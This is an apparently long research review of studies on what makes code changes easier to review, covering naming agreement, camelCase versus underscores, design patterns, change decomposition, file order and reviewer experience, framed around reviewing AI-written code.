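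Across whole projects, Zou and colleagues found almost no correlation (−0.02) between experience, measured as authors' average number of merged pull requests, and the share of pull requests that were fully consistent in style. But contributors within a project can differ widely from its average, so this isn't strong evidence against the pattern Hellendoorn and colleagues found among individual contributors.

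Statistical controls only partly separate style from quality. Zou and colleagues controlled for how many pull requests each author had already merged and how many issues the author had reported, which amounts to comparing authors with similar records. But two people with three merged pull requests each can differ a lot in skill, and the more careful one may follow the conventions more closely and also make fewer mistakes. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to randomly give reviewers one of two versions of the same change that differ in style but contain the same defects.

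The link between style and skill may also differ for coding agents. An agent that has never worked on a project can write correct code that looks nothing like the project's existing code. The correlations from before 2016 don't show how often maintainers would reject such code for its style.

### Preference for predictable code

Casalnuovo and colleagues kept the meaning of the code constant and asked people which version they preferred. They recruited 60 participants through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and required them to answer three questions about Java code correctly first. The participants had a median of 4.5 years of experience with Java. Each of them saw 80 pairs of equivalent lines, such as this one:

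```java
outPacket = new byte[10 + length];
outPacket = new byte[length + 10];
```

Participants chose the line that the general model rated as more probable 61.9% of the time, compared with the 50% one would expect from guessing. The results depended on how the two lines differed:

| Difference between the lines | Pairs in which most people preferred the more probable line |
|---|---|
| Swapped sides of a comparison | 80% |
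| Removed unneeded parentheses | 67.5% |
| Swapped parts of a sum or product | 65% |
| Added unneeded parentheses | 50% |

People tended to prefer the version with more parentheses, regardless of surprisal. Casalnuovo and colleagues suggest that extra parentheses make code easier to read by showing the order of operations. Readers sometimes want code to be more explicit than programmers usually make it, and a model that learns only how common a form is will not capture that preference.

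An agreement rate of 61.9% is fairly modest, and it would probably be lower for typical pairs, since Casalnuovo and colleagues picked pairs with some of the largest differences in surprisal. Preferring one form also doesn't necessarily make the other harder to review. Most Java programmers would prefer `length + 10`, but few would need more than a moment to understand `10 + length`.

*How do Humans and LLMs Process Confusing Code?* (Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues, 2025) describes another experiment by Casalnuovo and colleagues, in which programmers answered questions about snippets that did the same thing but differed in perplexity. The programmers took longer and made more mistakes with the less predictable versions, which supports the idea that unusual code takes more effort to understand.

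### Confusing code

Abdelsalam and colleagues compared perplexity with brain activity, using recordings from an earlier experiment by Bergum and colleagues. In that experiment, 24 programmers each worked through 72 trials with short Java snippets while electrodes recorded their brain activity and an eye tracker recorded where they looked.

Some snippets contained an "atom of confusion", a small piece of valid code that programmers often misread. Others contained a clean version that does the same thing:

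```java
// confusing
int R = 3 + V1++;

// clean
int R = 3 + V1;
V1++;
```

In the confusing version, readers can easily forget that Java adds the old value of `V1` to 3 and only then increases `V1`. Bergum and colleagues found that programmers reading such code show a stronger electrical signal at the front of the head, peaking roughly 600 milliseconds after they look at it. Language researchers see the same signal when a sentence ends with a plausible but unexpected word.

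Abdelsalam and colleagues calculated the perplexity of each token with an open-weight coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. Perplexity was higher at the atoms of confusion than at the matching places in the clean snippets. Across snippets, the correlation between perplexity and the strength of the brain signal was 0.47 at the atoms and 0.05, indistinguishable from zero, at the matching places.

They also searched the snippets for peaks in perplexity, without using the list of known atoms. This search found 64% of the atoms, along with 112 places in the clean snippets. At these places, perplexity correlated with the brain signal (0.31), so peaks in perplexity may track some confusion in ordinary code too.

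But the experiment is a weak test of structural familiarity. When searching for peaks, Abdelsalam and colleagues excluded names and types, because these often come early in a snippet, where a model has too little context to predict them. They also excluded control flow, because those regions were too broad to show exactly what was confusing. The snippets had variables called `V1` and `R`, and none had an architecture. An increment in the middle of a sum can also mislead almost any programmer, whereas a change that breaks with the billing program's three layers mainly confuses someone who knows them.

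### Readability ratings

Wang and Barr use surprisal as one input to a formula that predicts how readable people find a piece of code. They don't use a single average for the whole text. They cite earlier work in which the number of lines in a Java class predicted judgements related to maintainability better than the cross-entropy of the whole class did.

The formula combines 11 measurements, five of which use surprisal. Three measure it at the beginnings of names, in the values assigned to variables, and in the most surprising literals (numbers and strings written directly into the code). The fourth measures how much surprisal varies between declarations. The fifth compares the surprisal of short names given 32 tokens of preceding context with their surprisal given 256. If a name such as `p` becomes much easier to predict with the longer context, a reader probably has to remember something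 from much earlier in the file to know what it refers to. The other six measurements include the number of operators per line and the length of the longest line.

One program in their data shows why location matters. It calculates the day of the week in very little code by hiding the offsets for the months in a string. All five developers who rated it gave it the lowest possible score. Wang and Barr's formula also gave it a low score, but four older readability formulas placed it between the 74th and 92nd percentiles.

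They tested the formula on 1,100 pieces of code from six datasets, comparing its scores with people's ratings by rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and around 0 when they are unrelated. The average correlation was 0.638 when they fitted the formula to five datasets and tested it on the sixth, and 0.631 when they fitted and tested it on different parts of all six. The best alternative, asking the general-purpose model GPT-6.1 Sol for a rating, reached 0.537.

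This is a clear improvement, but the test was not fully independent because Wang and Barr had used all six datasets to choose the 11 measurements. The result is also for the whole formula, not for surprisal alone. The number of operators per line had the largest weight.

Wang and Barr then made Java and Python classes less readable in 13 ways. When they shortened names or replaced them with unrelated ones, the formula scored the worse version lower in 90.8% of Java cases and 80.5% of Python cases. GPT-6.1 Sol, when asked directly for a rating, did so in 99.0% and 95.1% of cases, although its ratings matched people's less closely than the formula's did on unaltered code.

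Most of the human ratings in these datasets are averages over several people, and in one dataset 121 people rated the code. Averaging removes the differences between readers that structural familiarity depends on. If the maintainer gave the three-layer billing change 5 out of 5 and the contractor gave it 2, the dataset would record 3.5, and a formula that predicted 3.5 exactly would be wrong about both readers.

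## Names the reviewer already uses

The maintainer and the contractor could rate the billing change differently just because of its names. The maintainer has read the word "invoice" in this program for years, while the contractor's last employer may have called the same thing a bill. Names also make up much of what a reviewer reads. *How Developers Choose Names* (Feitelson, Mizrahi and colleagues, 2021) cites an estimate that names account for about a third of the tokens and two thirds of the characters in large open-source projects.

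In the variable name `overdue_invoices`, "invoices" refers to a concept the reader knows from the business, and the plural suggests that the variable holds a list. She can also use the name to search for other places where the program handles invoices and check that the new code treats them the same way.

A name is descriptive if it tells readers what the thing is or does. It is consistent if the codebase always uses that word for the concept and never uses it for anything else. A reviewer knows a name if she has already seen it used for that concept, and only this counts towards structural familiarity. Suppose the contractor's last employer wrote `late_bills`:

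| Name | Descriptive | Consistent | Known to the maintainer | Known to the contractor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `overdue_invoices`, the project's usual name | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| `late_bills` | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| `od_inv`, if that were the project's usual name | No | Yes | Yes | No |

Even the project's usual name can be new to a maintainer who has never opened that part of the code.

Much of the research on names is about whether they are descriptive. Hofmeister, Siegmund and Holt, in *Influence of Identifier Length and Semantics on the Comprehensibility of Source Code*, found that programmers detected defects faster when names were full words rather than abbreviations or single letters. This is a good reason to avoid `od_inv` in a new project, but it does not show that the name would slow down a team that had used it for ten years.

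### How often two people choose the same name

Feitelson and colleagues asked 234 students and professional developers to name variables, constants and functions in programs. Most of the programs existed only as short descriptions. One gave benefit points to credit card customers, and another moved a mouse through a maze to find cheese. People tend to reuse the words in a question, so many participants, typically native Hebrew speakers, read the descriptions in Hebrew and gave names in English.

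To measure agreement, Feitelson and colleagues estimated the probability that two developers would choose the same name:

p₁² + p₂² + … + pₖ²

Here p₁ is the share of people who chose the first name, and so on for all k names. Suppose 50% of developers would call a variable `invoices`, 30% `bills` and 20% `statements`. The probability that two of them choose the same name is 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04, or 38%.

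Across 47 versions of the naming questions, the median probability that two people chose the same name was 6.9%. The researchers had already evened out differences in spelling and capitalization, so those don't explain the low figure. The true figure is probably a little lower, because the formula counts each answer as agreeing with itself. If 40 people gave 40 different names, it would still produce 2.5%. Agreement was high only when one short word was the obvious choice. For example, of the 35 people who named the maze from a Hebrew description, 28 called it `maze`.

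In one question, people had to name the number 4, the most benefit points that a customer could earn in a month. Nearly everyone included "max", but only some mentioned the month, and people called the points benefits, treats, gifts, bonuses or rewards. Feitelson and colleagues attribute this variety to three choices, which people may not make consciously or in order: what concepts to include, what word to use for each, and how to arrange the words. Three reasonable options for each choice would allow 27 names.

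The wording of the task strongly influenced the names people chose. When the description was in English and used the word "benefit", almost everyone included that word in their names. A team might therefore get more familiar names just by describing tasks in the project's own words.

These percentages suggest that an author, human or AI, who doesn't look for a concept's existing name will rarely choose the same one by chance. They don't show how often a reviewer will come across an unfamiliar name, because the participants were naming things in imaginary programs, whereas in a real project many concepts already have a name that the author can copy.

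### What the replications changed

Regev, Soloveitchik and Feitelson (2021) later found similarly low agreement in *Using Non-Verbal Expressions as a Tool in Naming Research*, which replaced key words in the descriptions with emoji and other small pictures. Among 46 respondents, the median probability of a match was 4.9%. On two of the 16 questions, all 41 answers were different.

Alpern, Lazer and colleagues (2024), in *Reproducing, Extending, and Analyzing Naming Experiments*, gave people real code with the variable names replaced by single letters. In one experiment, 71 people named the variables in a program that scored a dairy company's quiz. In another, 45 people named the variables in three short functions from GitHub. The median probability across both experiments was 6.0%.

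The names were shorter this time, averaging 9.8 letters instead of 11.8. Single-word names made up 22% of names in the original study, 35% in the quiz program and 48% in the GitHub functions. Alpern and colleagues suggest that people could use shorter names because the pieces of code were small.

One constant in the quiz program held the number of points for a correct answer, and 95% of the names people gave it included "score", "points" or an abbreviation. But 29 people connected the points with the answer and 20 with the question, and nobody mentioned both. Only about 40% included the idea that the answer had to be correct. So much of the disagreement was about which details to include, not about what to call the main concept. A reviewer who would have written `correct_answer_score` would probably have little trouble with `points_per_question`.

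In a third experiment, Alpern and colleagues tested ways to get better names from 150 people. Judges graded each name from 1 to 10 by how much it helped them understand the variable's role. Names averaged 5.59 from people who received no advice, 5.60 from people who had read that long, detailed names are better, and 6.22 from people who had learned to think through the three choices. These grades measure how descriptive the names were. The judges knew the scenario but had no codebase to compare the names with, so a detailed new name could easily have outscored a short one that a real team had used for years.

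### Understanding someone else's name

People were much better at understanding names than at coming up with the same ones. When Feitelson and colleagues asked what `arrangeFilesByName(files)` does, 98 of 100 people said that it sorts a list of files. They agreed less about what it returns, with 69 expecting a sorted list and 29 saying that it could return nothing, in some cases because it might reorder the original list.

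Another function, `pay(hours, rate)`, belonged to a program for a factory. From the name, 49 people thought it calculated a worker's wages, and 36 thought it transferred the money. A reviewer who wrongly believed it only calculated wages could approve a change that called it twice and paid everyone double.

Someone who knew the project might avoid this mistake, because she would have seen what its other `pay` functions do. Familiarity would then improve the detection rate as well as the speed of the review. The experiment can't confirm this, because participants saw the names outside any project. Feitelson and colleagues recommend discussing names explicitly in code review, to make sure people make the same assumptions about them.

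### camelCase and underscores

Binkley, Davis and colleagues (2012), in *The impact of identifier style on effort and comprehension*, ran five studies with 150 participants on two ways of joining words in a name, camelCase (`overdueInvoices`) and underscores (`overdue_invoices`). The words are the same in both, so any effect of familiarity here comes from the format alone.

In the first study, 135 students, some of whom had never programmed, read a phrase such as "extend alias table". They then clicked on the matching name among four drifting clouds, where the wrong answers were near misses such as `expandAliasTable`. The students chose correctly 89% of the time with camelCase and 84% with underscores, but took an average of 3.5 seconds with camelCase and 3.1 with underscores.

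Most of the programmers in this group had learned camelCase, so it is possible to look for an effect of familiarity. Binkley and colleagues divided the students into four levels of computer science training, from none to more than two years. In their statistical model, each additional level was associated with finding a camelCase name about 0.1 seconds faster and a name with underscores about 0.1 seconds slower. General skill does not easily explain this, since it should have made students faster with both. This is the most direct evidence in these naming experiments that people read what they are used to more quickly.

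It is still weak evidence. Binkley and colleagues write that training in one style seems to harm performance with the other, but the slowdown with underscores was not statistically significant on its own (p = 0.13). Only the difference between the two trends was significant (p = 0.034). The researchers also did not randomly assign students to learn one style, and training did not measurably change how style affected accuracy.

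They repeated the task with an eye tracker and 15 people at another university, most of whom had learned underscores. This group took 5.4 seconds with camelCase and 4.5 with underscores. Familiarity could explain the difference, but the first group was also slower with camelCase, and this time training was not significantly linked to the effect of style.

Familiar words may have helped in the eye-tracking version too. Phrases from source code, such as "get next path", took about 0.75 seconds longer to find than everyday phrases such as "river bank". Binkley and colleagues suggest that the code phrases may not be part of people's everyday vocabulary. But there were only eight phrases, so some other difference between them could be responsible.

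Which style was faster also depended on the task. When the students had to mark every line containing a certain name in a code fragment, those who found all the lines took 15.9 seconds with camelCase and 17.2 with underscores.

In the task most like a review, 19 of the programmers studied two Java methods and explained aloud what the methods did. Their explanations scored 7.2 out of 10 with camelCase and 7.5 with underscores. The programmers studied the code for 142 seconds with camelCase and 149 with underscores. Neither difference was significant. A study of 19 people could miss a modest effect, but there is little reason to expect a large one. Even if every name in the less familiar style took a reviewer 0.4 seconds longer to read, a change with 50 such names would take only 20 seconds longer to review.

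### Names that contradict the code

A name's accuracy matters much more than its format. In *Measuring the Impact of Lexical and Structural Inconsistencies on Developers’ Cognitive Load*, Fakhoury, Roy and colleagues asked 25 students to find bugs in Java methods of about 30 to 40 lines. An eye tracker recorded where the students looked, and a headband measured oxygen in the blood at the front of the brain, which rises with mental effort.

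The researchers took the methods from open-source projects, planted one bug in each, and made several versions of each. In one version, names or comments contradicted the code. For example, `firstIndexOfAny`, which only looks up a position, became `setFirstIndexOfAny`, and its comment said it finds the last match instead of the first. A list called `searchStrings` became `potentialString`, as if it held a single item. Another version had poor formatting and extra complexity, and a third had both kinds of problem.

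| Version | Students who found the bug | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Original names and layout | 13 of 17 | 3 min 21 s |
| Contradictory names or comments | 13 of 20 | 5 min 13 s |
| Poor layout and extra complexity | 11 of 20 | 4 min 3 s |
| Both | 8 of 18 | 4 min 57 s |

Contradictory names and comments raised mental effort considerably, and these students' averages barely overlapped with those for the original version. Effort was greatest at the misleading names but also rose elsewhere in the method. The students took more than 50% longer to finish. The evidence that they found fewer bugs is weaker, because the success rates would have been nearly equal if two more people had failed with the original version.

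Students' mental effort did not rise significantly when the code had poor layout, extra complexity, or both, although they did worst on the version with both. Four students showed less effort on that version than on the original, and all four missed the bug. Fakhoury and colleagues point out that people who can't follow the code may not show high effort. Low effort therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a reviewer has understood the change.

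This experiment is about good naming, not familiarity. A method called `setFirstIndexOfAny` that sets nothing would confuse almost any Java programmer, and misleading names can also lead readers to wrong conclusions. But the students' remarks show how a mismatch can take up time. Six of them noticed a code comment describing a condition that wasn't in the code, and said they had looked for that condition.

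### A second word for the same thing

A reviewer may have to do a similar search when new code introduces a synonym, even an accurate one. The name `fetch_late_bills` is easy to understand, but the maintainer has to check whether late bills differ from overdue invoices.

"Late bills" might not mean the same thing as "overdue invoices". Some accounting programs use "invoice" for what customers owe the company and "bill" for what the company owes its suppliers. "Late" could mean past the due date or past a grace period, after which the company sends a reminder. The reviewer searches the codebase for "bill" and gets a page of results about billing addresses. Then she reads the query, which selects unpaid rows from the `invoices` table with a due date before today, and concludes that late bills are overdue invoices. If the AI had used the project's own words, she could have started by checking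 whether the query was right.

In this case the answer was only a few lines away, but in a larger change it might be in another file. The synonym also causes problems after the review, because a developer who searches for "overdue" to change how the program handles these invoices will not find this function.

Feitelson and colleagues warn that synonyms can leave developers unsure whether two words mean the same thing or differ slightly. They recommend that a project agree on a list of terms, and that developers mark any real distinction by adding a word instead of using a synonym. This advice is sensible, but they did not test it. None of these experiments gave reviewers the same change once with the project's word and once with a synonym, so nobody has measured how much time reviewers spend checking whether the two words mean the same thing.

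Sometimes the check would be worth the time. If the billing program did keep supplier bills in a separate table, the maintainer would realise that `fetch_late_bills` either had the wrong name or read the wrong table. The contractor, who is used to calling invoices bills, would probably not notice the mismatch.

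## Architecture, decomposition and the reviewer's knowledge of the codebase

The maintainer knows the billing program's three layers as well as its names, so she can predict where each part of a change will be. If a change lets staff cancel an invoice, she can go almost straight to the service, because the rule about which invoices staff may cancel belongs there and should be the only really new part.

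She can also notice what is missing. Suppose every existing service function that alters an invoice writes an entry to an audit log, and the new function doesn't. Nothing in the diff points to the missing entry, but the maintainer looks for one because she knows the neighbouring functions all write one. The contractor would have to read several of those functions to learn that the log exists.

If the author had put the whole feature into one route function, the maintainer could still ask about the log. But she would have to read the function line by line, because the rule, the query and the log entry could be anywhere in it.

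### Design patterns before and after a course

The experiments closest to this situation are about design patterns, which are standard solutions to common problems in program design. A design pattern describes how several classes (units that group data with the functions that use it) work together, whereas a programming plan covers a few lines of code. In the Observer pattern, for example, one object keeps a list of others and notifies them all when its data changes. A programmer who recognises the pattern knows there must be a list somewhere, and that adding an object to it is enough to keep that object up to date.

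In *A Controlled Experiment in Maintenance Comparing Design Patterns to Simpler Solutions*, Prechelt, Unger and colleagues gave 29 professional software engineers four small C++ programs to change. Each program had a version with a design pattern and a simpler version that did the same thing. The engineers worked on two programs one morning, took a course on design patterns that afternoon and the next morning, and then worked on the other two. About half of them knew nothing about patterns before the course.

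This is nearly a test of structural familiarity, because the code stays the same while the readers' knowledge changes. If familiarity matters, the course should help people more with the pattern versions than with the simpler ones. These are the average times in minutes for the first task on each program:

| Program and pattern | Pattern, before course | Simpler, before course | Pattern, after course | Simpler, after course |
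|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock ticker (Observer) | 46.6 | 18.5 | 20.0 | 16.2 |
| Boolean formulas (Visitor) | 47.1 | 52.2 | 42.4 | 29.5 |
| Communication channels (Decorator) | 27.5 | 46.5 | 29.8 | 45.9 |
| Graphics library (Abstract Factory) | 40.5 | 36.4 | 33.5 | 28.1 |

Only the stock ticker clearly fits the prediction. Engineers who had not taken the course needed 28 minutes longer to change the Observer version than the simpler one, while those who had taken it needed only about 4 minutes longer. So knowing the pattern removed most of the extra time.

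In the Boolean formulas program, the course seems to have helped engineers more with the simpler version. The Visitor pattern puts each operation on a data structure into its own class, and the program already had two such classes for printing formulas. Prechelt and colleagues suspect that engineers who had not yet taken the course imitated these classes without analysing how they worked.

Each average comes from only six to eight people, and different people worked on a given program before and after the course, so some of these differences could be due to chance. The engineers also wrote their changes on paper and could not test them.

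Vokáč, Tichy and colleagues (2004), in *A Controlled Experiment Comparing the Maintainability of Programs*, repeated the experiment with 44 paid participants, mostly professionals, in a real programming environment. This time the Observer pattern helped, and even people with little or no knowledge of patterns used it intuitively. The Visitor pattern caused a lot of confusion, and the results for the other two patterns were similar to the original ones. FORRT's replication database entry, *A controlled experiment in maintenance*, lists three further attempts, two with mixed results and one that failed. The stock ticker result is therefore weak evidence that knowing a design saves time.

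### How the code is split

The communication program shows that decomposition can matter whether or not the reader knows the pattern. The program could already log, compress and encrypt the data it sent, and the engineers had to add error correction. The simpler version was a single class that turned each feature on or off with a flag. In the Decorator version, each feature was a separate class wrapped around the basic channel. In Python, creating a channel might look like this:

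```python
# one class with flags
channel = Channel(compress=True, encrypt=True)

# one wrapper per feature
channel = Compress(Encrypt(Channel()))
```

Of the 15 engineers who worked on the single class, 13 made errors. Those who worked on the wrappers made none and were 38% faster. They only had to write one new class, while the engineers working on the single class had to edit the code in several places and keep the features in the right order. The course made no significant difference to how long either version took, so familiarity with the pattern doesn't explain the wrappers' advantage.

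But the wrappers made it harder to create a channel that both compressed and encrypted data. Six of the 14 engineers who used wrappers got it wrong, compared with none of those who used flags. The wrappers have to be in the right order. In the Python example, data passes through the outer wrapper first, so the program compresses it and then encrypts it. Swapping the wrappers would encrypt the data first, and encrypted data hardly compresses.

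These were maintenance tasks, and the times include designing and writing the change. A reviewer shares only the work of finding and understanding the relevant code. She would probably find one new wrapper easier to check than edits scattered through a large class, but she would also have to check the line that puts the wrappers together. In one task, however, the engineers only had to read the code and work out when resetting a channel would return a certain result. The relevant code was in one class in the simpler version and spread over several in the other. People seemed faster with the single class, but the task took only about five minutes and the results were inconclusive.

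### Comments that name the pattern

Readers may not need to recognise a design themselves if a comment names it. Prechelt, Unger and colleagues (1997), in *Two Controlled Experiments Assessing the Usefulness of Design Pattern Information*, tested this with 74 students in Karlsruhe and 22 in St. Louis, all of whom had studied design patterns. Everyone worked on the same well-documented code, but some versions had extra comments naming the patterns and each part's role in them. These comments made up only 2% to 5% of the lines.

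One task was to add a new operation to a program for handling trees of text. In Karlsruhe, 15 of the 38 students with the extra comments got the main part completely right, compared with 7 of the 36 without them. The students with the comments weren't faster overall, but everyone worked on paper and couldn't test their code, so some may have finished quickly with wrong answers. In St. Louis, where students wrote the code on computers, 4 of the 8 with the comments succeeded, compared with 3 of the 8 without them, but those with the comments took 52 minutes on average, while the others took 68.

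The researchers explain that such comments show a reader which parts of the program matter for the task and which she can ignore. The maintainer gets much the same advantage from knowing the three layers. A coding agent could offer a similar hint in the pull request, for example by writing that the cancellation feature follows the existing refund feature. The contractor would then know which code to compare it with. But the hint would save time only if it were true, which the reviewer would have to check.

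### Splitting a change into separate pull requests

Change decomposition is how an author divides a change into pieces for review. It doesn't affect structural familiarity, because the project ends up with the same code however the change is divided. An agent could follow every convention in the billing program and still put the overdue-invoices page and an unrelated clean-up of the date code into one pull request.

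*The effects of change decomposition on code review* (di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues, 2018) tested how such mixing affects reviews by 12 software developers and 16 graduate students. The participants first got to know a Java version of Pac-Man, about 3,000 lines long, by adding three small features. They then reviewed about 100 lines of changes in seven files. One part of the changes gave an enemy new behaviour, and the other moved a method that all the enemies used into a shared class. Half of the participants got both parts in one pull request, and the other half got a separate pull request for each part. Each participant could find three planted defects, so the maximum for each group of 14 was 42.

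| | One combined pull request | Two separate pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Defects found | 20 of 42 | 17 of 42 |
| False alarms | 6 | 1 |
| Suggested improvements | 7 | 19 |
| Median review time | 13 min 51 s | 12 min 39 s |

Only the difference in false alarms was statistically significant (p = 0.03). The detection rates were 48% and 40%, and the experiment had too few people to rule out a real difference in either direction. The groups did about equally well on questions about the purpose of the change.

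Even the result for false alarms is fairly weak. The researchers tested several outcomes without adjusting for the number of tests, which makes it more likely that one would look significant by chance. But the result is plausible. One reviewer of the combined change said that only one class used a certain method, when other classes in the same family used it too. Screen recordings showed that participants with separate pull requests looked for context more often, which would help them avoid such mistakes. A reviewer who knew the program well would probably have avoided this mistake in either group.

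Di Biase and colleagues also describe an earlier study by Tao and Kim, in which students reviewing separate changes did better on review tasks but took about the same time. Together, the two studies suggest that splitting a change improves some results of a review but doesn't make the review much faster.

### Where the defect appears

A reviewer may also miss a defect because of where its file appears in the review. GitHub and similar tools list changed files alphabetically, and most reviewers start at the top. Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022), in *First Come First Served*, examined 219,476 pull requests in 138 Java projects and found that later files received fewer comments. This held after they accounted for the number of changed lines and for test files, which often come last and attract fewer comments anyway.

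In one experiment, 106 people reviewed five short files, two of which contained a defect. One defect was in a discount rule. According to its documentation, customers at membership levels 2 to 4 should get 10% off, but the code left out level 2. The other defect, a missing `break` statement, made the program charge too much for shipping to the UK. About half the participants saw the discount file first and the shipping file last, and the rest saw the shipping file first and the discount file last.

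| Defect | Found when its file came first | Found when its file came last |
|---|---|---|
| Discount rule | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
| Missing `break` | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |

The difference was significant for the discount rule but not for the missing `break`. On average, participants had the first file on their screen for 8.6 minutes and the last one for 6.1. Most didn't believe a file's position had affected whether they found the defects.

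A program's architecture partly determines this order. The overdue-invoices change touches `invoice_routes.py`, `invoice_service.py` and `invoice_store.py`, which a review tool would show in that order. The query, where an author might type "<=" instead of "<", is in the last file. In the version that puts everything in one function, the query is in the only file. A familiar architecture could therefore make this defect harder to find, at least for someone who reads from top to bottom. But a maintainer who knows that queries belong in the store can open that file first. The effect is also probably smaller for a change this short. Fregnan and colleagues chose five files partly because they expected position to matter less in smaller changes.

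Dividing code among many functions or files can also make some defects harder to find, wherever the files appear in the review. Fregnan and colleagues cite an experiment by Baum and colleagues on working memory, the ability to keep information in mind during a task. Reviewers' working memory was related to how well they found defects that span several places in the code, but only weakly related to how well they found other defects. Knowing the architecture might reduce the demand on the maintainer's working memory, because she doesn't have to memorise what each layer does while she reads.

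### Reviewers who have seen the file before

The experiments above varied the code or how reviewers saw it. Other researchers have used project records to compare reviewers who know the code with reviewers who don't. Bosu, Greiler and Bird, in *Characteristics of Useful Code Reviews*, analysed about 1.5 million review comments from five large Microsoft projects. When people reviewed a file for the first time, 32% to 37% of their comments were useful, depending on the project, compared with 65% to 71% for people who had reviewed the file before. The share kept rising until a reviewer had seen the file about five times, then levelled off at 70% to 80%.

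Having edited the file made less difference. In the Bing project, it raised the share of useful comments from 60% to 71%, but in the Exchange project only from 62% to 63%. Reviewers who had edited a file ten times did no better than those who had edited it once. Bosu and colleagues suggest that many teams have new developers review a file before letting them change it, so even someone who has edited it only once has usually reviewed it before.

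These percentages measure the share of comments classified as useful, not the share of defects found. The researchers asked seven developers which comments on their own code had been useful, and used the answers to help build a program that classified the rest. The program's most important input was whether the author later changed a line next to the comment. The developers did not count questions as useful if the reviewer asked them only to understand the code, and newcomers naturally ask more of these. A newcomer could therefore find as many defects as a regular reviewer and still have a lower share of useful comments. The percentages also call for caution because *Leveraging Reviewer Experience in Code Review Comment Generation* cites ratings that showed no significant link between knowing a file and writing useful comments.

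Still, reviewers seem to learn quickly. *Code Reviews Do Find Bugs*, an Entropic Thoughts blog post that discusses similar figures from Microsoft, estimates that one or two hours of reviewing may be enough to get to know a new part of a codebase. If this rough guess is even nearly right, reviewers would soon get used to an AI's unfamiliar design, provided the AI kept using it.

### Experience and missed bugs

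In *Investigating Code Review Quality*, Kononenko, Baysal and colleagues studied missed bugs instead of comments at Mozilla, which develops the Firefox browser. They took the lines that later bug fixes removed or replaced and traced them back to the changes that had last edited them. If a reviewer had approved such a change, the researchers counted the review as having missed a bug. By this measure, 54% of 28,127 reviews missed at least one.

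The true figure is probably lower, because Mozilla's tracking system doesn't separate bugs from feature requests and the researchers had to treat every change as a bug fix. If the team later rewrote a correct line to add a feature, the original review could count as a failure.

People who had completed more reviews of any kind missed fewer bugs, both across the whole project and in each of its three largest modules. Project-wide, a reviewer with ten times as much experience was only about 3 percentage points less likely to miss a bug. Reviewers with more requests waiting for them missed more bugs.

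Experience with a particular module is closer to structural familiarity, but the results for it are unclear. Kononenko and colleagues had to leave it out of two of their four statistical models because it overlapped too much with other factors, and they dropped it from a third because it didn't improve the model enough. In the fourth, for Firefox on Android, reviewers with more experience of the module missed slightly more bugs, perhaps because they got the most difficult changes. The models explained only 12% to 17% of the variation, so whether a review misses a bug depends mostly on factors they don't include.

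Thongtanunam, McIntosh and colleagues (2016), in *Revisiting Code Ownership and its Relationship with Software Quality*, studied modules in six releases of Qt and OpenStack, two large open-source projects. They classed a contributor as lacking expertise in a module if, in the six months before a release, she had written at most 5% of its changes and done at most 5% of its reviewing. Modules with a larger share of these contributors were more likely to have defects after the release, after the researchers accounted for the module's size and how much it had changed. The relationship was significant in five of the six releases.

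In four releases, modules were less likely to have defects if more of their contributors had written little of the code but reviewed a lot of it. This fits the Microsoft finding that people get to know code by reviewing it.

The study doesn't show that inexperienced reviewers let the defects through. The people without expertise included some who wrote the code, and they may have introduced more bugs. Modules with many contributors will also tend to have many people with small shares, and these modules may have more defects for other reasons, such as being harder to coordinate. Thongtanunam and colleagues couldn't separate these explanations because they had to drop the number of contributors from their models, as it was too closely related to the share of people without expertise.

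### From knowing the code to knowing similar code

The studies of Microsoft, Mozilla, Qt and OpenStack compare people with different amounts of experience. They don't compare how the same person reviews different versions of the code, so they don't directly show that reviewers do better with new code when it resembles code they know. That conclusion follows only if experienced reviewers do better because they know how the code is organised, and if this knowledge carries over to new code.

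Experienced reviewers also know many things unrelated to how the code is organised. The maintainer may know that the company never chases customers for invoices they are disputing, so the page of overdue invoices should leave those out. She would catch code that included them in both the three-layer version and the single function. If most of her advantage comes from such knowledge, writing code the way she expects will not help her find many more defects, though it may still save her time.

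Some of the advantage may come from skill at reviewing rather than knowledge of the project. Teams choose their reviewers, and people who are good at reviewing may get more requests and so build up more experience. Experience would then partly reflect skill, and a skilled reviewer might do well with any reasonable design.

Reviewers' knowledge of a file may also be too specific to carry over to a new one. Someone who has reviewed `invoice_service.py` five times may remember that one of its functions returns dates in local time, which has caused trouble before. They have no such memories of a new file with the same layout. They could even carry over a wrong assumption, for example that a new function for supplier bills treats negative amounts the same way as the one for invoices.

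A familiar architecture can also be a poor one. A team that has always added features by putting flags in one large class would find another flag familiar, but 13 of the 15 engineers who had to extend such a class made errors. Adding the flag might make the next review easier but the program harder to change later.

A direct test would need two projects with different architectures and a group of reviewers from each. Everyone would review the same new feature with the same planted defects, but half of each group would see it written in one architecture and half in the other. If structural familiarity helps, each group should do better with its own architecture. If both groups do better with the same version, that version is easier to review.

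## How familiar-looking code can hide errors

A maintainer who knows that every billing function writes to the audit log can notice when a new one doesn't. But she might also be so used to seeing the log entry that she assumes it is there and reads on. Structural familiarity could therefore either raise or lower the detection rate.

Both could be right, for different errors. The missing log entry breaks the pattern, so knowing the pattern helps the maintainer notice it. But suppose the team has recently let staff cancel invoices. The team's older queries, written before this change, all select every invoice with `paid = 0`, which now includes cancelled ones. The query for the new overdue-invoices page does the same, so the page lists invoices that nobody owes. Because this error is part of the pattern, the maintainer can compare the new query with the older ones and find nothing wrong.

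Familiarity shouldn't help a reviewer catch an error like this, and it could make the error harder to spot. The maintainer has read `paid = 0` so often that she has little reason to stop and check it. The contractor has to work out what the condition means, so he or she might ask which invoices it matches.

An error can also go unnoticed when it breaks the pattern. If the author types "<=" instead of "<", only one character differs from what the maintainer expects. She may miss it if she recognises the line at a glance instead of reading the operator.

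### Predicting what a program prints

*What Makes Code Hard to Understand?* (Hansen, Goldstone and Lumsdaine, 2013) tested whether experienced programmers do better or worse when code violates their expectations. The researchers asked 162 people to write down the exact output of ten short Python programs. Each program had two or three versions, 25 in all, and each person saw one randomly chosen version of each program. Most participants came from Mechanical Turk, and 94 of them had used Python for a year or less.

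Of the 1,602 answers, 1,007 were perfect. Overall, each additional year of Python experience raised the odds of a perfect answer by about 9%.

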